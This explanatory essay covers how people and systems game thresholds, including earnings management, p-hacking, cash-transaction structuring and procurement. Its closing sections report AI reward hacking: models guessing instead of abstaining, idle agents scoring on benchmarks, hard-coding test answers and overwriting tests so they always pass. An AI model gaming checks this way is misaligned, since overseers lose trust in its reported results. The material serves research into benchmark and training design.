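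### Companies that just make a profit

The cause of bunching in company accounts is harder to establish. *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) studied American companies' quarterly earnings between 1974 and 1996 and found that companies managed earnings to report a profit, to match the same quarter of the previous year, and to meet analysts' forecasts. Reporting a profit seemed to matter most. Companies that appeared to have pushed their earnings just over a threshold did worse the next year than a comparison group, as they would if they had borrowed from future earnings.

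That evidence doesn't distinguish false accounts from real business decisions. A company can move from a small loss to a small profit by understating its bad debts, but also by delaying maintenance or cutting prices to sell more before the quarter ends. Degeorge and colleagues count all of these as earnings management and don't try to separate them.

In 1997 David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found the same jump in annual earnings, with too few small losses and too many small profits. They estimated that 30–44% of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit.

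Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that the researchers' own methods could have produced the jump. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide earnings by market value, but investors tend to value loss-making companies less. Suppose one company earns a cent a share and trades at $5, while another loses a cent a share and trades at $1. Divided by share price, their earnings are 0.2% and −1%. The loss is now five times as far from zero as the profit, which leaves a gap just below zero even if neither company managed its earnings. Samples can also exclude more small losses than small profits, for example by including only companies that analysts follow. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of the distribution alone does not show that companies manage their earnings.

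Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton had made the jump disappear by changing the method, but had not shown that the original method created it. The median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and nearly $2 billion in the largest. A researcher who doesn't divide earnings by company size, and uses the same width of earnings band for every company, will miss a jump that is there. When Burgstahler and Chuk matched the width of the bands to company size, they found the jump in undivided earnings in the three larger groups, but the evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

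*Discontinuities and Earnings Management*, by Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, provides more direct evidence from companies that had settled shareholder lawsuits and restated their earnings. The jump at zero was smaller in the restated figures than in the original ones, but still there. Since both sets of figures came from the same companies, the difference must reflect misreporting. The remaining jump could come from how researchers measure earnings, or from real decisions, such as a late price cut, that restating the accounts would not undo.

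Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the jump at zero earnings vanished soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American financial reporting. If the researchers' methods had caused the jump, it should have survived the Act. According to *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025), the jump did survive in quarterly earnings, which do not have to be audited. These findings make earnings management a more likely explanation, although other things also changed around 2002, and the jump persisted in Europe after the European Union tightened its audit rules in 2006.

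### Research results just under 0.05

By convention, a research result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, which makes it easier to publish. The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A researcher whose p-value is 0.06 might drop a few observations or add another variable and get 0.04, a practice known as p-hacking.

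In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Abel Brodeur and colleagues checked 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals for signs of gaming. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just under 0.05. They estimated that the surplus made up 10–20% of the barely significant results.

Journals could create a jump at 0.05 without anybody changing a result. Suppose researchers submit 100 papers with p-values just above 0.05 and 100 with p-values just below it, and journals publish half of the first group and all of the second. Readers would then see twice as many results just below 0.05 as just above it. Brodeur and colleagues argued that this preference for significant results could not fully explain the dip and the hump they found.

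A later study, *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023) by Brodeur, Scott Carrell and colleagues, used papers submitted to an economics journal, including those it rejected. The p-values already bunched in the initial submissions, so the journal's choices can't fully explain the pattern. Peer review had little overall effect on it. Authors may still have held back disappointing results before submission.

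Rounded numbers are a problem here too. Researchers usually judge significance by dividing an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A ratio of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is 2, just past the threshold. But before rounding, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the unrounded ratio could have been anywhere from 1 to 5.

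Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz (2022) corrected for this in data that Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes had collected from 25 economics journals. The original analysis of more than 21,000 tests had found signs of p-hacking, particularly in two common methods. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time, and instrumental variables estimates an effect from an outside source of variation. After the correction, the evidence at the 0.05 threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

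Advance commitments are another way to test whether researchers' choices are responsible. In 2024 Brodeur, Cook and colleagues published an analysis of 15,992 tests from randomised trials in economics. Trials that were only registered in advance had much the same pattern of p-values as unregistered ones, but registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Researchers who write such plans may be more careful anyway, but the difference is what one would expect if the plans leave less room to adjust the analysis.

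### Effects outside the window

Bunching estimation assumes that the threshold affects nobody outside the window. If it does affect people outside the window, both the fitted curve and the estimate of the surplus are wrong. Two recent criticisms concern this assumption.

*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often can't hit a threshold exactly. A self-employed builder may have to either take another job or turn it down, and so end up somewhat above or below the income she wanted. The surplus then spreads out, and some of it falls outside the window.

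Suppose that without a kink in the tax schedule, each of seven income bands would have 100 people. Because of the kink, the bands have 100, 110, 130, 160, 130, 110 and 100 people, a surplus of 140. A researcher who leaves out only the middle three bands and fits a line to the other four gets a baseline of 105 people per band. Measured from that baseline, the surplus is 105, a quarter less than the true 140.

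In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the usual method underestimated people's responsiveness to tax by as much as half. In over 90% of the simulations, the true value fell outside the method's 95% confidence interval, the range meant to contain it 95% of the time. Their alternative, which needs no window, models people as choosing from a limited set of incomes and uses the spread of the surplus to estimate how far apart those incomes are. For small businesses in South Africa, it gave estimates about twice as large as the usual method's. Businesses with paid tax advisers bunched more tightly than others, which the usual method would have missed. But the new method relies on its own model of how people miss their targets, so it may do less well where they miss for other reasons.

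The other criticism is that a threshold can affect firms far from it. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) explains this with a model in which firms are either small or large. Suppose that each year 10% of small firms become large and 10% of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms are large. Now suppose that a tax on large firms leads a fifth of the small firms that would have grown to stay small. Only 8% of small firms now become large each year, and the share of large firms eventually falls to 8/18, or about 44%.

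In any one year, the tax holds back only 2% of small firms, so there might be little bunching at the threshold. But a firm that doesn't grow this year starts the next year smaller than it otherwise would have, and the effect builds up. Many of the missing large firms would have grown far beyond the threshold, outside the range a bunching study covers.

Finland had a threshold of this kind from 1973 to 2009. Firms with annual depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their equipment and other assets) above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below it. Jysmä and colleagues estimate that the tax reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and that there were fewer firms than expected even at more than eight times the threshold. It also reduced employment, capital and output at the affected firms by about 10%. A standard comparison of firms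 above and below the threshold, before and after Finland abolished it, found almost no effect. It treated firms that had stayed small to avoid the tax as if the tax had not affected them.

Jysmä and colleagues predicted what firm sizes would be without the threshold, using only records from before it was abolished. The prediction closely matched firm sizes afterwards. Most bunching studies can't check their predictions this way, because the threshold they study is still in force.

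## When does a threshold become a security weakness?

Firms and taxpayers who bunch at a tax threshold want a smaller bill, and most don't mind appearing in the records, while money launderers and thieves want to stay out of them. If a bank examines only payments above 10,000, anyone who knows the threshold knows which payments the bank ignores.

Staying below such a line can take little effort, because many activities can be divided. A taxpayer who wants to stay below a notch has to report less income, but someone moving money can split the same total into smaller payments. Moving a total of M under a line at T takes at least M/T payments, so if each payment takes time and trouble worth c, hiding the whole amount costs at least cM/T. If c is 50, moving 100,000 under a line of 10,000 costs at least 500. Halving the line doubles that cost, but the bank then has to examine many more honest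 payments.

The bank could instead add up the pieces and apply the threshold to the total. That works only if it can tell which pieces belong to the same person, which is hard when one person can use many identities.

Secrecy also weakens the statistical evidence. Bunching estimation detects people who stop just short of a threshold, but people who expect investigators to look there have a reason to stay well away from it. A smooth distribution is therefore less reassuring in cash deposit records than in tax returns.

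### Reporting large amounts of cash

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where police and tax investigators can search them. A report identifies the people involved but isn't an accusation.

The Treasury set the amount in 1972. The bank had the duty to report, so a customer who kept each deposit below the line triggered no report and arguably broke no law. Courts disagreed about whether prosecutors could charge such customers. In 1986 Congress settled the matter by making it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. The crime depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who happens to bank $9,000 a day is innocent, but somebody who divides honestly earned money to avoid the report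 is guilty.

The Treasury then made the $10,000 reporting threshold harder to avoid. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, banks have since 1987 had to add up each person's cash transactions over a day. In 1992 Congress also authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions, including deposits that look like structuring. This second rule depends on the bank's judgement and applies below the threshold, so a customer can't be sure of escaping notice by staying under $10,000.

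Under this second rule, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities in each year from 2019 to 2023. Many of the officials GAO interviewed said that the cash reports force criminals to behave in ways that make them easier to catch. On this view, the threshold is useful partly because criminals know where it is and try to avoid it. But the 900,000 figure leaves out whatever the banks missed and probably includes some harmless customers. Bank staff told GAO that some people split a large transaction when they learn about the form because they dislike giving personal details.

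The usefulness of the cash reports themselves is harder to judge. Institutions filed about 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal in that period. Yet an estimated 96% of the agencies with direct access used the reports, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. These findings are compatible because investigators mostly search the reports for the names of people they already suspect. Nobody can know in advance which names those will be, so the low share of reports opened doesn't make the whole collection useless.

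A better test is whether investigators could manage without the reports. About 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said these would have been about as efficient to use. The portal figures are also imprecise, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read a report's main details on the results page without opening it.

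The $10,000 threshold has never changed, so inflation has made the rule much stricter. The equivalent of $10,000 in 1972 was about $72,880 in 2023, and a threshold at that level would have removed at least 90% of the reports. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of those filed in 2023. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, but some banks and credit unions put it at $10 to $81. For the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023, the total would be about $71 million at the lowest figure and $1.7 billion at the highest.

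Official reviews have sometimes disagreed about what to do. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that institutions could file far fewer reports without harming enforcement. In 2008 GAO favoured leaving the reporting threshold at $10,000, according to American Banker's *Government Study Hurts Case for CTR Relief*. Its 2024 review recommended reducing the number of unused reports, by raising the threshold or exempting more customers. IRS criminal investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work, and an estimated 76% of agencies expected an increase to make it harder for them to fight crime.

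Pressure to raise the amount grew in 2026. FinCEN (2026) proposed broad changes to banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, with comments due by 9 June. That day, Representative Warren Davidson and other House Republicans wrote to ask for higher reporting thresholds (Orrick, 2026). They put the cost of complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act, which covers much more than cash reports, at $59 billion a year. In July, FinCEN's director said that the Treasury might act on the thresholds, although the proposal had left them out (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*).

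A FinCEN order summarised by PolicyRisk lowered the reporting threshold in listed areas near the south-west border, requiring money-services businesses there to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more between March and September 2026. A lower threshold is easier to justify where investigators expect more crime, since more of the extra reports are likely to be useful.

### Contracts just below the line for open competition

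In public procurement, the officials who buy for the government may be the ones who avoid scrutiny. Governments usually require open competition for large contracts and allow a simpler procedure for small ones. The simpler procedure saves time but gives officials more say over who wins. The officials' own agency estimates the contract's value, so it controls the number that determines which procedure applies.

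A Czech reform of July 2006 created several thresholds of this kind. For construction contracts below 20 million koruna (about $1 million), an agency could invite at least five firms of its choice instead of holding an open auction. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared contract values before and after the change. In a narrow band just below the thresholds, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Officials favoured round numbers before the reform too, so the comparison with earlier years removes much of the effect of rounding.

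Firms with anonymous owners became roughly three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the line, an increase of about three percentage points. Such firms could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates, so outsiders couldn't check whether an official owned any. When an anonymous firm won one of these contracts, the price was also about nine percentage points higher relative to the official estimate. The contracts may have differed in ways the data didn't record, so the higher prices don't prove that the officials overpaid.

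Hungary introduced a similar threshold in 2011, at 25 million forints (about $90,000) for goods and services. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a large spike in contracts just below it and fewer than expected above it. Agencies seem mainly to have bought less to keep control over the choice of supplier. Splitting large projects does not seem to explain most of the spike, because the spike remained after Szucs combined each agency's contracts with the same supplier in the same year.

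Contracts awarded under the simpler procedure cost about 9% more than those awarded competitively at the same threshold, and the winners were about 32% less productive. But part of that gap comes from which officials chose to keep contracts below the threshold. A corrupt or careless official has more reason to shrink a contract, and would probably pick a weaker supplier even in an open auction. After allowing for this, Szucs estimated that the procedure itself raised prices by 8% and lowered suppliers' productivity by 12%. Officials were also willing to give up more of a contract's value to avoid an auction when a firm with links to the governing party was bidding. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), again reports higher prices, less productive suppliers and an advantage for connected firms.

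His simulations also show how a threshold can limit the damage when officials game it. An official who shrinks a contract to fit below the threshold has less money to give to a favoured firm. With a threshold below about 15 million forints, this effect outweighed the worse choice of suppliers, and average productivity rose. The best threshold in the 2017 simulations was about 6 million forints, a quarter of the actual one.

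In Italy, by contrast, manipulation was associated with better results on several measures. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, studied public works between 2000 and 2005, when thresholds at €200,000 and €300,000 limited officials' discretion. Contract values bunched below both. Manipulated contracts attracted fewer bidders, but the works took less time, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and the winners were less likely to be in financial trouble. The bunching occurred in bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not in municipalities, whose leaders face elections.

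When a 2006 reform moved the Italian threshold, manipulation fell but results got worse. Coviello and colleagues infer that many appointed officials had been avoiding rules too strict for the work and using their freedom to rehire reliable contractors. Much of this was not gaming as defined here, because it also served the goal of well-built public works.

American federal contracts show a similar pattern. The threshold for simplified purchasing rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 financial year. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that contracts bunched strongly below the threshold and that those subject to the stricter rules performed worse, with more delays and cost overruns. Raising the threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, because the paperwork had deterred some purchases. He put the best threshold at $345,000, a figure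 that depends on his model's estimate that officials who share the government's aims handle over 82% of transactions.

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Czech and Hungarian data covered prices and suppliers but not whether the work finished on time, while the Italian and American data included delays and overruns. A contract can cost more and still be carried out better. Countries also differ in how much officials abuse discretion and how strict the ordinary rules are.

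Later work complicates the contrast between honest and corrupt countries. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) examined further Czech reforms in 2012 and 2016 and found that the bunching moved with the thresholds. Prices fell when a reform reduced discretion, but they did not rise when a reform increased it. In *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) used confidential records of Italian corruption investigations and found that discretionary procedures were associated with corruption only when officials also limited competition.

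In Colombia, officials must hold some form of auction whatever the contract's value, and the thresholds only determine how elaborate it is. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that contracts bunched just below the thresholds there too. Officials mainly shrank contracts to fit below the lower threshold and seem mainly to have split them to fit below the higher one. Manipulation around the lower threshold did almost no harm to the results. Since officials could not handpick a supplier on either side of a threshold, the bunching probably reflects a wish to avoid paperwork. A spike below a procurement threshold is therefore a reason to look at the contracts, but weak evidence of corruption on its own.

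### Card payments without a check

Before shops had fast connections to banks, they could accept card payments below a certain amount without the bank's approval. The trade calls this amount a floor limit, although it is a threshold in the terms used here. Telephoning the bank about every small purchase would have cost more than it saved. The limit capped the loss on each purchase but did little to cap the total, because a thief with a stolen card could keep spending below the limit until the shop received a list of stolen cards.

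Contactless cards brought back a similar zone, this time without a PIN. The British limit started at £10 in 2007 and reached £100 in October 2021. The rules also required a check after either £300 of contactless spending or five payments in a row, depending on which test the bank used. Under the second test, a thief could still make five payments of £100, for a total of £500, but could no longer spend indefinitely. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British payment firms, stopped setting these amounts. Card providers with good fraud controls can now choose their own.

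Losses rose after the limit went up to £100. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put fraud on contactless cards and devices at £19.1 million in 2021, £34.9 million in 2022 and £41.5 million in 2023. Contactless spending also grew as shops recovered from the pandemic and larger purchases became eligible, so the higher limit can't be blamed for the whole increase. A fairer comparison would use losses per pound spent and count the time customers and shops saved.

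### Choosing when to sound an alarm

A defender who lowers a threshold leaves less room for an attacker but stops more innocent activity. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for an automatic alarm. Suppose a water plant compares a flow meter's reading with the expected flow once a minute. In normal operation, the difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 litre. The alarm sounds if the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction.

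An attacker who controls the meter can make it report false readings to conceal a loss of water. The alarm does not sound as long as the false readings differ from the expected flow by no more than the threshold. With 1,440 readings a day, the attacker can hide at most 1,440 times the threshold each day.

| Threshold | False alarms | Most an undetected attacker can hide in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 litres | about 66 a day | 2,880 litres |
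| 3 litres | about 4 a day | 4,320 litres |
| 4 litres | one every 11 days | 5,760 litres |
| 5 litres | one every 3 years | 7,200 litres |

Raising the threshold from 2 litres to 4 doubles the hidden loss but cuts false alarms by a factor of about 700. The lowest threshold limits the attacker's gains the most, but only while operators investigate the alarms, and they will soon stop if they get 66 false ones a day. The best threshold depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes, how much damage a litre does, and how likely an attack is.

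Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argued in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that defenders should judge alarms by comparing the most damage an undetected attacker could do over a given time with the average time between false alarms. Researchers often count how many of a fixed set of attacks a detector catches, but this can be misleading because an attacker who knows the threshold will choose an attack that stays below it. Urbina and colleagues found that many published detectors did little to limit such attacks, and that detectors with a memory of past readings generally limited them better.

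The water plant shows why a running total helps. Each minute, the plant subtracts an allowance of 1.5 litres from the size of the difference and adds the result to the total. The alarm sounds when the total passes 5 litres. In normal operation the difference averages only 0.8 litres, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. An attacker who hides 3 litres a minute adds 1.5 litres to the total each minute and sets off the alarm by the fourth.

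In a day, the attacker can hide at most 5 + 1.5 × 1,440 = 2,165 litres. That is about half of what the simple alarm allows with a threshold of 3 litres, and false alarms would average less than one every four months instead of four a day. The calculation assumes that errors in one minute are unrelated to errors in the next, so a meter that drifts slowly would cause more false alarms.

The running total has its own floor of zero, which makes the alarm harder to evade. Without that floor, the total would fall far below zero during a quiet night, and an attacker could use up that margin in the morning before the alarm sounded.

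### Thresholds on the computation used to train AI

Some laws on advanced AI apply above a certain amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then also test the model and report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 uses 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model. Legislators chose computation because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

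As training methods improve, models need less computation to reach the same capability. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train now takes 3 × 10²⁵. It falls below the Californian threshold but stays above the European one, even though it is just as capable.

This has already happened to some extent. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some more capable than any earlier model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

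None of this is evidence of gaming, because computation is expensive and developers would want to use less of it even if no law mentioned it. A company that deliberately stayed below 10²⁶ to avoid regulation would be hard to distinguish from one saving money. Bunching estimation is unlikely to help, because there are few frontier models and developers rarely publish how much computation they used. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so a researcher relying on them could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

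Inflation has made the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold stricter by bringing transactions of smaller real value above it, while better algorithms have made the 10²⁶-operation compute threshold looser by letting more capable models stay below it. Congress could tie the dollar amount to a price index, but adjusting the compute threshold would require a measure of how much capability each operation yields, which is far harder to agree on.

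## Do trained AI systems exploit floors and thresholds?

Compute thresholds apply to the companies that train AI models, but developers also score the models' answers, both during training and on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Many of these scoring rules contain a floor or a threshold, and models can come to exploit them without anyone intending it.

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model typically produces several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If the model happens to try a trick that scores well, it will use the trick more often, whether or not it understands the scoring rule or is trying to score well.

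Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model answers a hard question four times, with three "I don't know" answers and one guess. If the guess is right, it scores 1, which is above the four answers' average of ¼, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all four answers score 0 and training favors none of them. Guessing can therefore raise the model's score but never lower it, however poor the odds. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a right-or-wrong reward of this kind quickly reduced "I don't know" answers to nearly zero in its training runs.

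### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why language models keep hallucinating, or stating falsehoods with confidence. They argue that the errors begin in early training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little to learn from when a person's birthday appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages that. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a flawed answer.

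Even a developer who never trains on a benchmark may use it to choose between versions of a model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last row of the table shows their scores with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
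|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A wrong answer scores zero, which acts as a floor. As with the gambling agents described earlier, someone else bears the loss, in this case the user who believes the answer.

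A penalty removes the floor. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with a probability q of being right expects q − L(1 − q) from answering. That is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer therefore sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The table shows a model's expected score when it answers instead of abstaining.

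| Confidence required (t) | Penalty (L) | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Exams for people have long used negative marking for the same reason, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option still gains by guessing, so a penalty that small deters only blind guesses. Candidates know the penalty in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to state theirs in each question.

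*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations of hallucination, which a change in grading would not address. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, since a model that abstains avoids a falsehood without giving the correct answer. The second explanation is that developers also train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In that case the metric itself is bad, and penalizing errors on benchmarks would not change it.

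Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so good behaviour under a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Telling a model about the penalty

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models, with and without stating the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose. Under a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

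They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The same change can therefore look like a loss or a gain depending on whether the scoring rule has a floor under wrong answers.

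*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded much less to penalties. The researchers told models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that wrong answers would carry penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if a model is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence was still useful. When the researchers used it to decide which of GPT-5-mini's answers to keep on a very hard exam, the model's average score under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for penalty size.

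The two experiments used different models and questions, which may explain much of the difference. The wording of the instruction can also matter. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction. When told to answer only if completely certain, the model abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of them. But when Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to answer, almost nothing changed.

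### Training with the penalty

Early attempts to train a single model with the penalty, instead of only mentioning it, failed to make the model follow whatever confidence target the user stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine training step that divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation.

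Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0. With a penalty of 9, they are −9, −9, −9 and 0. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, both groups become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the larger penalty discourages wrong answers no more than the smaller one. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know", and such groups were rare.

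He et al. removed the division and limited the largest penalties as training went on. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still below the 90% the user had asked for.

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to refuse every question. Wrong answers now score below zero, while "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model is wrong so often that answering everything loses points on average, refusing everything scores better, and training may stall there. Once the model almost always refuses, nearly every group of four or eight responses consists entirely of refusals that score 0, so training has no higher-scoring answer to reinforce.

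Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out when training leads a model to abstain even on questions it could answer. Developers usually add a force that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but in the paper's analysis that force fades at the same rate as the reward signal. The average reward still climbs towards zero, so a developer tracking it would see steady improvement. Within ten training steps in the experiments, a small model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The paper proposes making the model always answer and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

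*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" in a model with 8 billion parameters. The outcome can depend on the model as much as on the rule. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two small models a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions. One cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the other eventually abstained every time. Penalising errors can clearly change what models do, but removing one exploitable floor may leave another in its place. Most of these training experiments used small models, so it is uncertain how often large ones get stuck in the same way.

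### A score for doing nothing

Benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, can contain an even simpler floor. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer requests such as changing a flight. Some requests are impossible under the company's rules, so the agent should leave the booking alone. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the database is unchanged at the end.

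Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes every task with an impossible request. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The idle agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

This floor can reverse a ranking. An agent that completes a quarter of the possible airline tasks and correctly leaves half of the impossible ones alone scores 15.5% + 19%, or 34.5%. That is less than the idle agent scores, even though the idle agent never helps a customer. An agent that dumps the entire database into its reply scores slightly higher than the idle one, because some tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

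WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a related fault. It used a language model to judge tasks with no valid answer, and the model accepted an empty reply as correct. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks in all and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the scoring of seven.

The idle agent was written by hand to probe the benchmark. Its score shows how much credit the rule gives for doing nothing, but it doesn't show that any trained model has learned to exploit this. Training on τ-bench's scores could encourage a model to do so, especially early on, when its attempts at real bookings mostly fail.

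### Passing the test without doing the task

Programming tasks usually have a threshold: code scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list, and the tests use three lists. A model could write a real sorting function, or it could write code that recognises the three lists and returns stored answers. Both score 1. An honest attempt that gets only two lists right scores 0, the same as submitting nothing. When the real task is too hard for the model, the code with stored answers may be the only one of its attempts that scores, and training will make the model more likely to write code like it.

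We can't easily tell how often models do this, because a model that games a test can get the same passing score as one that solves the task. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier check of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software faults. Agents passed the tests with incorrect code on 5.2% of the tasks. That figure includes ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

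Some tests are easier to tamper with than to pass. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a computer that the agent could write to. Without the password, an agent couldn't read the tests, but it could still replace them with ones that always pass and score 100% without solving anything.

CVE-Bench measures whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The benchmark passed any agent whose query contained that word, whether or not the database ran the command. Zhu and colleagues fixed this and a second shortcut, which reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points.

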